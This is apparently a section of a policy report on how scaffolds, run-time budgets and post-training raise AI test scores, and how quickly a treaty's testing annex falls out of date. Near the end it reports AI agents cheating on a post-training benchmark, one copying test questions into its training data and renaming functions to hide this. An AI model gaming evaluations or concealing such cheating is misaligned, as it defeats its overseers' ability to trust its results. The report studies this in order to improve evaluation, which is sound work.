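Better scaffolds and larger run-time budgets have raised the scores of unchanged AI models by between 0 and 37 percentage points. The gains tend to be small on coding tests that ordinary scaffolds already handle well, and large on unfamiliar tasks with many steps. Researchers know much less about how quickly these gains arrive. Two comparisons of old and new releases of the same scaffold found no clear gain over about six months and a year. Yet a single project can greatly improve a poor scaffold, probably within weeks, which is faster than any of the treaty procedures described so far.

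### How a scaffold raises a score

A language model only produces text. The scaffold lets it act by repeating a short cycle:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the history of the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the longer history back to the model, shortening it first if necessary.
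5. The cycle ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, notes that scaffold design choices affect what input a model receives, which actions it can take and what happens to its errors.

Without a command line, a model can only describe a break-in, so the first few tools make a great difference. Further tools often add little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Either way, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual result on 45 hard programming problems.

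Scaffolds also manage the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some summarise the history when it grows too long, but the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent does not, so an attempt fails when the window is full. A full window ended 11 of 45 attempts by a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, though mostly on tasks that it also failed with other scaffolds. Context handling matters more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which a package of such techniques nearly doubled a small model's score in a window of 20,000 tokens.

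A scaffold can also make the model plan before it acts, or add a step that checks its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three designs. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a basic loop. In the second, it writes a full plan and then carries it out. The third has separate planner, actor and rater roles. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and the plan-first design 6.4. In attempts where a tool call failed, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the design with a rater. This may be because the rater catches errors and sends the work back, but Starace did not test this explanation.

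The simplest method is to let the model try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has a $p = 0.2$ chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Real gains are smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When they used tests to pick a correct answer from the five attempts, the average score rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. It would have risen above 99% if the models had the same chance of success on every task.

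When the models had to choose their own best attempt, without the tests, the average reached only 72.3%. Repeated attempts therefore help most when someone can recognise success. A hacker often knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test that accepts a single answer understates the danger. Someone following an AI model's instructions for making a biological weapon may need long laboratory work to find out whether they succeeded, which makes repeated attempts much less useful.

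### Larger run-time budgets

AISI limits each task in its main set of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this setup understates what models can do. It keeps the cap so that results remain comparable over time, and because models would otherwise succeed too often for the tests to measure their limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

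The institute allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, in its cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small company networks. An even larger budget would probably have raised scores further, especially for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that a fixed budget understates newer models' abilities by more.

AISI also tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A new version has new weights, so this was not a gain on an unchanged model. A treaty would have to require a new test for such a version even if the company kept the model's name.

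A large budget helps only if the scaffold uses it well. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 57.8% of tasks with a scaffold that used 3.9 million input tokens, but 52.1% with one that used 256.9 million. In their own experiment, two models attempted 50 command-line tasks in each of three scaffolds. For each model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the 8-point difference came close to statistical significance. The OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose did.

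Those figures include the tokens spent on failed attempts. For the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, they work out at about 574,000 tokens per attempt with OpenCode and about 13,000 with Goose. A cap of 100,000 tokens would probably leave most of Goose's attempts alone and stop many of OpenCode's. (The scaffolds report their tokens in different ways, which may explain part of the difference.)

Costs in money vary just as widely. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models and found that a specialised scaffold could in some cases match the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls tenfold a year, so in those cases a new scaffold was worth about two years of progress. The comparison depends on the general scaffold they used as a baseline, and a specialised scaffold may work only on the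 benchmark its developers built it for. Even so, drafters who write a budget into an annex should choose the budget and scaffold together, because the same cap can be generous for one scaffold and far too small for another.

### Differences between scaffolds

AISI measured the advantage of almost 40% in late 2024 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. At each date, it compared the strongest model in a minimal ReAct scaffold with the strongest combination of a model and an outside developer's scaffold. The figure appears to be a relative increase, for example from 40% to 56% of tasks, rather than 40 percentage points.

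New models in the minimal scaffold scored lower than the best combination of model and scaffold from the previous generation. At that time, a good scaffold raised scores on this benchmark more than a new generation of models did. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less useful or because the models were approaching the maximum score. Developers may also have needed more time to build scaffolds for the newest models.

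Starace tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, but a software fault at the model's provider interrupted many attempts. The gap is 14 points if the interrupted attempts count as wrong answers, and 28 points if they are left out (56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater). When Starace counted only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once, the gap was close to 14 points.

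Neither figure measures the effect of the scaffold's structure alone, because ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other designs had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran the models without their extended reasoning mode, which might have done some of the planning that the better scaffolds supplied. The effect also varied by model. For example, GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points on the harder questions. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions this did not hold for the Anthropic models. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap once the interrupted attempts were excluded.

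Chance can also produce such differences. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs of one model in one scaffold differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hard problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, the same share as an unchanged repeat. Switching models changed 26%.

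On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. In the other four, OpenCode trailed another scaffold with one of the two Qwen models. The gap was 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. But on the hard problems, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

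An annex that prescribed one scaffold could therefore produce an accurate score for one company's model and understate another's by 10 points or more. The error could be larger for a model fine-tuned for a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to a different one.

The 37-point gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games run by the ARC Prize Foundation in which players have to discover the rules and goals for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation published both results on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

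The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same scaffold. A testing annex is meant to find out how much a model can do, so the higher score would be the relevant one. A neutral scaffold would have missed more than a third of the possible score in this case, but governments would be tempted to prescribe one because it looks fair to every company.

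### Scaffolds rewritten by AI models

Engineers usually improve a scaffold by studying failed attempts and changing the code, and AI models can now do this work too. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the scaffold around DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model whose weights stayed fixed. The team used a benchmark of legal assignments, such as drafting a contract, in which another AI model grades the completed work against a long list of criteria.

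In each round, Opus 4.8 read the earlier results, copied the best scaffold so far and added one change. A separate program tried the new version three times on 24 development tasks and kept it only if its overall score, which included a small penalty for cost, rose by at least one point. The team tested the final scaffold on 100 tasks not used in the rewriting. The share of criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, but the share of tasks on which the model met every criterion rose only from 0% to 5%, so an annex that counted only complete successes would have recorded a gain of 5 percentage points instead of 16.7.

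Much of the improvement came from file handling. The model often wrote a sound document but saved it under the wrong name or in the wrong folder, where the grader did not look. One change that put files in the right place raised the score on the development tasks from 72.8% to 79.2%. A human user could have found a misplaced file in seconds, so part of the gain only corrected a test that had understated the model's ability. But if a treaty annex specified an equally clumsy scaffold, its test would also understate ability, and a dangerous model might pass as safe.

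Wang and colleagues compared rewriting a scaffold with spending the same computing power on more attempts, giving each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the average share of tasks solved by three models. In the last column, a task counts as solved if at least one of the five attempts passed the tests.

| Method | Without tests to check answers | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
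| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt revised repeatedly | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold rewritten for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting the scaffold never gave the best result, although rewriting it separately for each task came close. Rewriting a single scaffold shared across tasks also failed to help on new tasks. Wang and colleagues let the models revise the shared scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

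Hugging Face's gain did carry over to new tasks, and several differences between the two studies may explain why. The legal scaffold began with obvious faults, while a command line and a short prompt are enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve. Hugging Face also ran more rounds and used a separate model to rewrite the scaffold, whereas Wang and colleagues had each model rewrite its own. However, Hugging Face did not test whether repeated attempts at the same cost would have done as well.

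Even the legal scaffold did not suit every model. A version from midway through the project raised another DeepSeek model's score by 14.4 points, but it raised the score of Nemotron-3 Ultra, from a different family, by only 0.4 points. Code that repaired faulty tool calls helped Nemotron, but instructions written for DeepSeek made Nemotron worse at tasks it could already do.

Wang and colleagues let models change their own scaffolds while playing 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and allowed each model 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 on average, compared with 43.3 when the scaffold stayed fixed, and GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The models wrote small tools, such as one that compared successive images of a game. On another set of long games, the gains were only 4 to 6 points. Wang and colleagues think rewriting the scaffold helps most when a task is hard and unfamiliar and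 gives detailed feedback.

A hacker who spends weeks on one company's network is in a similar position. The network is unfamiliar, most attempts reveal something about it, and a tool written for it does not have to work on any other network. Testers who run a general scaffold on a list of secret tasks would probably miss this kind of gain.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models could improve scaffolds for four kinds of task, scoring the rewritten scaffolds on tasks the models could not see. Over 111 runs, the gains varied greatly with the task and the starting scaffold, and depended more on which model did the rewriting than on the coding scaffold it worked in. A new model may therefore raise the scores of older ones by writing better scaffolds for them.

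### How quickly the gains arrive

Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to estimate how fast scaffolds improve. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an estimate by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same Qwen model throughout. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench tasks twice. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens as early ones but did not solve significantly more tasks. The ten-minute limit on each task may have hidden some benefit, since an attempt that uses more tokens is more likely to run out of time.

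Liu and Han ran a similar check with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which did about equally well in a current release of Claude Code and in one from a year earlier. This is the closest anyone has come to running a test under a year-old annex. But with only 45 tasks, the check would miss even a 13-point difference between two scaffolds about half the time. Both releases also have to be cheap and convenient for ordinary programmers, while an attacker or a determined tester cares mainly about success.

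The table lists these comparisons with the other gains on unchanged models, including two further cases. Starace cites a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of that benchmark, by Pimpale and colleagues. Liu and Han mention an advertised gain for a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

| Model and test | First score and date | Later score and date | Days between | Source |
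|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% with little elicitation, date unknown | 62.2% with more elicitation, 2025 or earlier | Unknown | Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, 50 SWE-bench tasks | Qwen Code 0.0.10, August 2025 or later | No significant gain with Qwen Code 0.10.3, by February 2026 | At most 201 | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, 45 hard SWE-bench tasks | Within one task of the later score, Claude Code from 2025 | 35 or 36 tasks, Claude Code from 2026 | About 365 | Liu and Han |
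| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 100 legal tasks | 63.4% of criteria, before July 2026 | 80.1% of criteria, by 1 July 2026 | Unknown | Hugging Face, on its own scaffold |
| GLM-5.3, test not named | Claude Code, score not given | 2.4 points higher in Zhipu AI's scaffold, by 11 August 2026 | Unknown | Vendor's claim, cited by Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 25 ARC-AGI-3 games | 43.3, 2026 | 77.5, 2026 | Same experiment | Wang and colleagues |
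| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, 3 September 2026 | 99.9%, 3 September 2026 | 0 | ARC Prize Foundation, with features designed by OpenAI |

Only the Qwen and Claude Opus 5 comparisons use scaffolds known to be months apart, and neither shows a clear gain. The large gains come from comparing a weak scaffold with a strong one from about the same time, so dividing them by a number of days would not give a meaningful rate of progress.

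The working time behind a gain is more informative. Hugging Face evaluated 22 rounds of changes, and the rewriting model worked for one to three hours on each, so it needed between 22 and 66 hours in all, plus the time for testing. Each evaluation cost roughly $120 to $160. The evaluations therefore came to

$$22 \times \$120 = \$2{,}640 \quad \text{to} \quad 22 \times \$160 = \$3{,}520.$$

A small company or a criminal group could afford that. Even if the tests took several weeks, the new scaffold would be ready in less than the 90 days in which an anti-doping list can become binding.

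ARC-AGI-3 shows how soon strong scaffolds can follow a new test. The paper that introduced it appeared in March 2026. By August, outside researchers had published a scaffold called VISTA and reported that Claude Opus 5 achieved perfect scores with it on all 25 public games. They could study those games while they worked, so the result may overstate how well VISTA would do on hidden ones. But an annex based on the scaffolds available in March would have been badly out of date by August.

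### Whether the gains level off

Gains from scaffolds seem to have levelled off on ordinary coding tasks, at least for now. AISI saw the advantage of outside scaffolds shrink after 2024, and Liu and Han found mostly small differences in 2026. Liu and Han also cite a study in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools. One likely reason is that developers now train models to plan and use tools, which models once needed scaffolds to do. The legal project also reached a limit, at about 83% of criteria on its development tasks. Many of the remaining failures needed deeper calculation or more precise citations, which are harder for a scaffold to provide.

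According to Gundlach and colleagues, developers may soon settle on the best scaffold designs, after which progress would slow, or scaffolds may keep improving as AI models help design them. The researchers expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. The GPT-6 Astra result supports this expectation, since one of the most capable models available still gained 37 points from better context management.

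Gains from better scaffolds shrink as scaffolds for a familiar kind of task mature, but they can be large again when a new kind of task appears. An annex for short, self-contained hacking exercises might keep the same scaffold for a year and understate models' scores by only a few points, if it started with a good scaffold and allowed a large budget. Tests of long attacks on whole networks are more like ARC-AGI-3, and an error of 15 to 35 points in the first year seems possible. In the invented example, the better scaffold added 11 points to Model A's score, which is more than the gains in most coding studies but well below those on the games.

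## Gains from post-training and their rate over time

Post-training can raise a model's score by 25 percentage points or more, which is more than most scaffolds add. Much of that gain comes from the first competent round of training, which developers normally finish before they release a model. How fast scores rise after that depends on the test. For a given amount of pre-training, the best scores on knowledge tests hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025, while scores in mathematics kept rising. AI agents can now post-train small models in ten hours, so the work takes far less time than any treaty procedure.

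### What post-training changes

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example tasks with good answers and adjust its weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning can find methods that were not in any example, but it needs tasks whose answers can be scored.

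Some of the gain from post-training comes only from helping models show what they already know. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested four small base models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models averaged 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often put their answers in the wrong format. With a few solved examples in the prompt and no chat formatting, they scored 22.6%. Across seven tests, the same change raised their average from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training.

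A testing annex has to state whether evaluators may fine-tune the model. If they may not, the test covers only the version the company submits. The company could have trained that version to refuse hacking tasks, and a thief with the weights could train the refusals away. If evaluators may fine-tune, they need the weights or a fine-tuning service from the company, and the score will depend partly on their skill. The company could also object that the evaluators taught the model to hack instead of revealing what it could already do. A few hundred examples of the right answer format would hardly justify that complaint, but thousands of worked examples of break-ins might. The annex would therefore need to limit the data and computing power evaluators may use.

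### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the effect of post-training on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, partly to judge how large a safety margin such tests need. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
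|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple, with examples in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| OpenAI's version of June 2023 | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| OpenAI's version of June 2023 | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. That scaffold had more tools, and at each step it generated eight possible actions and used a separate model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose one. The scaffold added 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

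The 25-point estimate of the gain may be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it chose tasks on which it expected these agents to perform differently. But OpenAI had probably not trained GPT-4 specifically for dangerous tasks, so an outsider who did might see larger gains on them. METR could also fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered fewer methods than full access to the weights would have.

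METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once it has been competently trained to act as an agent. For an annex, it matters a great deal whether a model is tested before or after post-training. A test of the base model would have shown a 5% success rate, but the model reached 30% in the same simple scaffold after OpenAI's post-training. The study does not give a rate of progress, because the 25-point gain covers everything OpenAI did up to June 2023, including its work before the first release in March.

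### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point rise on one test may mean more than a 10-point rise on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains from post-training enhancements into pre-training compute. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same improvement as an enhancement provides.

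Suppose that Model A, from the invented example, took $C = 10^{24}$ FLOP to train:

1. Without fine-tuning, Model A scores 38.
2. With fine-tuning, it scores 52.
3. The company's models without fine-tuning gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. To gain 14 points that way, the company would need $C' = 10^{24} \times 10^{14/20}$, or about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is

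$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{14/20} \approx 5.$$

On this test, a company that kept to the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues could use fine-tuning to match a model trained with five times the permitted compute.

The result depends heavily on the third step. If a tenfold increase in compute brought only 10 points, the same fine-tuning would have a compute-equivalent gain of $10^{14/10}$, or about 25.

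Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. One was Toolformer, a small model whose developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of Toolformer's own training compute, and for most of the reviewed methods the figure was below 1%. (The review also covers prompts and scaffolds.)

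The gains were often narrow. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. The estimates are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments.

Later work has exposed a weakness in the third step, which assumes that more compute reliably brings a higher score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less, so there may be no single value of $C'$. It also found that scores level off as compute grows. If an enhancement lifts a model above that ceiling, no amount of pre-training would match it, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.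 The gain also depends on the baseline. For the small base models that gained 10 points from a better prompt, any later fine-tuning would look impressive if measured from their original score. A very high compute-equivalent gain may therefore mainly reflect a poor starting point.

### The best score for a given amount of pre-training

Zhang and colleagues made a more dependable comparison by using the best post-trained models instead of the base models. They collected scores for about 5,000 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and tested about 2,400 more themselves. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed.

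The analysis does not use the single highest score because it may come from a model that has seen the test questions. For example, a model with a name beginning "Benchmaxx", built on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, scored 48% on a hard mathematics test, while the next best model from the same base scored 8%.

The boundary is an S-shaped curve,

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}},$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, $y_0$ is the lowest score, $L$ is the distance from there to the ceiling, and $a$ and $\beta$ set the position and steepness of the rise. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models.

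To see whether the boundary moved, the researchers split the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering the quarters through March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If about 98% of the newer models still lay below the old curve, better post-training had not raised the best attainable score.

| Benchmark | Subject | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Old boundary on newer models | Effect of post-training |
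|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many fields | 56% | Held | Small |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Held | Small |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Held | Small |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Held | Small |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Too low at first | Large |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Too low, especially at first | Large |

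"Held" means that between 96% and 100% of the newer models lay below the old curve. The extra models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, gave much the same result. The old curve was still the upper limit on most tests. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the best scores rose mostly among models with a lot of pre-training.

The boundary moved on the two tests where post-training helps most, so better post-training is a likely cause. But newer base models may also have learned from better data with the same training compute, so a rising boundary does not prove that post-training improved the results of a fixed model. A stable boundary is more informative because it suggests that neither post-training nor data made much difference.

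Leaked questions could also explain rising scores in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in 90 results on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Models released after the problems became public did slightly better than their scores on an older test predicted, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These results suggest that not every AI test soon becomes outdated. A test in an annex made up of factual questions about pathogens might stay accurate for a year or more, as long as it was used to compare models with similar amounts of pre-training. Hacking is probably more like mathematics, because a program can check whether an attempt worked, so the task suits reinforcement learning.

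The evidence has limits as a guide for a treaty. The models are open-weight, and most are weaker than the leading commercial ones. The benchmarks are older sets of questions, whereas the largest scaffold gains came on long, unfamiliar tasks. A 98% boundary also leaves out the top 2% of models, and a treaty on dangerous abilities is largely meant to catch those exceptions.

Model size is a much worse measure of capability than compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Much of the rise is probably because developers now train small models on far more text. An annex that exempted small models from testing would therefore become outdated quickly, even for tests of knowledge.

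### Post-training by AI agents

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to find out whether AI agents can do post-training themselves. An agent receives a small base model, a test to improve it on, internet access and one high-end graphics processor for ten hours. Each agent faces all 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests. Agents may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another AI model checks their work for cheating, and a run that fails the check gets the base model's score.

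In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a programming test on which the base model solved none of 20 sample problems. Claude first tried to train Gemma on about 203,000 examples and ran out of time. It then cut the number to 20,000, fixed a problem with a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, Gemma solved 37.3% of the problems. The use of Claude cost $4.62, and ten hours on the processor cost at most about $30.

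Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that chooses methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. The table compares the system with the best agent of March 2026 and with the versions that the base models' developers released.

| Test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Developers' versions |
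|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
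| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9. In about 14 months, the best agents went from closing 6% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions to closing 72% of it. The comparison is imperfect because the maintainers tightened the benchmark's defences against cheating in July 2026.

This is a dated series of gains on unchanged base models, but it mostly shows agents catching up with the developers' versions, which had already reached 51.1. Agents surpassed those versions only on BFCL. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach scores of around 30 fairly easily, since an agent mainly has to teach a base model to follow instructions and format its answers. They thought further progress would probably require reinforcement learning, a stronger model as a teacher, or new methods. The latest agents have scored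 above 30.

### Dated gains on unchanged base models

In a few cases, a later round of post-training outperformed the developer's own post-training of the same base model, or improved a model the developer had already finished.

| Model and test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, BFCL | 67%, Google's version of 2025 | 89%, by March 2026 | 22 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, BFCL | 84%, Hugging Face's version of 2025 | 91%, by March 2026 | 7 points |
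| Gemma-3-4B, GPQA | 31%, Google's version of 2025 | 33%, by March 2026 | 2 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PostTrainBench | 13.1, Alibaba's version, date unknown | 30.0, by November 2026 | 16.9 points |

The Gemma and SmolLM gains come from agents in PostTrainBench. Google and Hugging Face trained their versions for many purposes, whereas the agents had to do well on only one test. A specialist could probably have achieved much of the 22-point gain in 2025, so dividing it by the months between the scores would overstate the rate of progress. The figure also warrants caution because the agent that produced it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions in other runs, apparently because the benchmark's publishers had labelled them as training data. The check for cheating should have caught this.

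An attacker would specialise in the same way, though, and would accept worse performance on unrelated tasks. The 22-point difference matters for a treaty because a general-purpose version's performance can understate what its base model could do at one dangerous task.

In the Qwen case, outside researchers changed a finished model. For *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues had stronger models carry out post-training on 281 practice tasks. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the records of 324 good sessions. The model had completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 PostTrainBench combinations before fine-tuning, and did so in all 28 afterwards. Its average score then roughly matched those of GPT-5.5 and the much larger GLM-5.2.

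The choice of fine-tuning examples strongly affected the score. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the Qwen model scored 5.8 before fine-tuning and 53.3 after it. The fine-tuned model scored 30.7 when Gao and colleagues removed only the sessions with bad working habits, and 26.1 when they removed only those that had brought no improvement. Two evaluators with the same budget could therefore get very different scores for the same model, so an annex that allows fine-tuning should specify the examples as well as the computing power.

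A model that passed an official test could change just as much after its release. If hacking skills transfer in the same way, an open-weight model could learn from a stronger model's records, and the only obstacle might be obtaining good records.

### Whether automation shortens the interval

For small models, automation has nearly eliminated the working time needed to apply a known method. It has also made expertise less important, because an AI agent finds the data, writes the code and corrects its own mistakes.

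Agents have not yet been shown to shorten the time between new methods. In the March 2026 study, all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it most, but in only a third of its tasks. *TrainExplorer* tries a wider range of methods, but it takes them from published papers. With the same model, GLM-5.2, it scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code, so a better scaffold can also speed up post-training.

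The base models in PostTrainBench have at most about 4 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are far larger, and post-training them takes many processors and much more time. Rank and colleagues note that even for small models, the developers' own post-training takes thousands of processor-hours. Criminals could therefore automate post-training for a small open-weight model sooner than for a stolen frontier model.

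Official evaluators can use the same agents. If an agent can fine-tune a submitted model for each dangerous task overnight, an annex could require this fine-tuning without making tests much longer. The evaluators would have to check the agent's work, because the best agent in the March study, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the one the check flagged most often, in 12 of 84 runs. It had copied test questions into its training data and in one case renamed functions to hide this. Keeping the treaty's test tasks secret and out of the agent's reach would prevent that kind of cheating.

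## Protocol age and the size of the resulting error

With one revision a year, even the two quickest treaty procedures would leave a testing annex between nine months and two years out of date. If better elicitation adds 2 points a year to a fixed model's score, almost any simplified procedure is fast enough. At 10 points a year, only the quickest are, and only with two revisions a year. Nobody has measured the yearly rate directly, but the evidence suggests it is closer to 2 points for familiar tasks.

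### From latency to protocol age

The age of an annex depends on three periods. Drafting time, $T$, runs from the end of evidence collection to the formal proposal. Latency, $L$, runs from the proposal to binding effect. The revision interval, $C$, is the time between one version becoming binding and the next. On its first day in force a version is already $T + L$ old, and on its last day it is $T + L + C$ old. If companies submit models at an even rate, the mean protocol age is

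$$T + L + \frac{C}{2}.$$

Companies may not submit models at an even rate, though. A company that expects a stricter test next year has a reason to submit a doubtful model just before the change, so the protocol's age on its last day in use matters more than its mean age.

The table assumes six months of drafting and, except in the last row, a revision every twelve months. All figures are in months, and the latencies are rounded.

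| Procedure | Latency | Age on first day | Mean age | Age on last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping list | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 1961 drug convention | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 1971 drug convention | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| CWC, no objection | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Ozone adjustments | 15 | 21 | 27 | 33 |
| CWC, Novichok listing | 20 | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| MARPOL, shortest periods | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
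| SOLAS, shortest periods | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| Health regulations, 2024 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 |
| SOLAS, four-year cycle | 24 | 30 | 54 | 78 |

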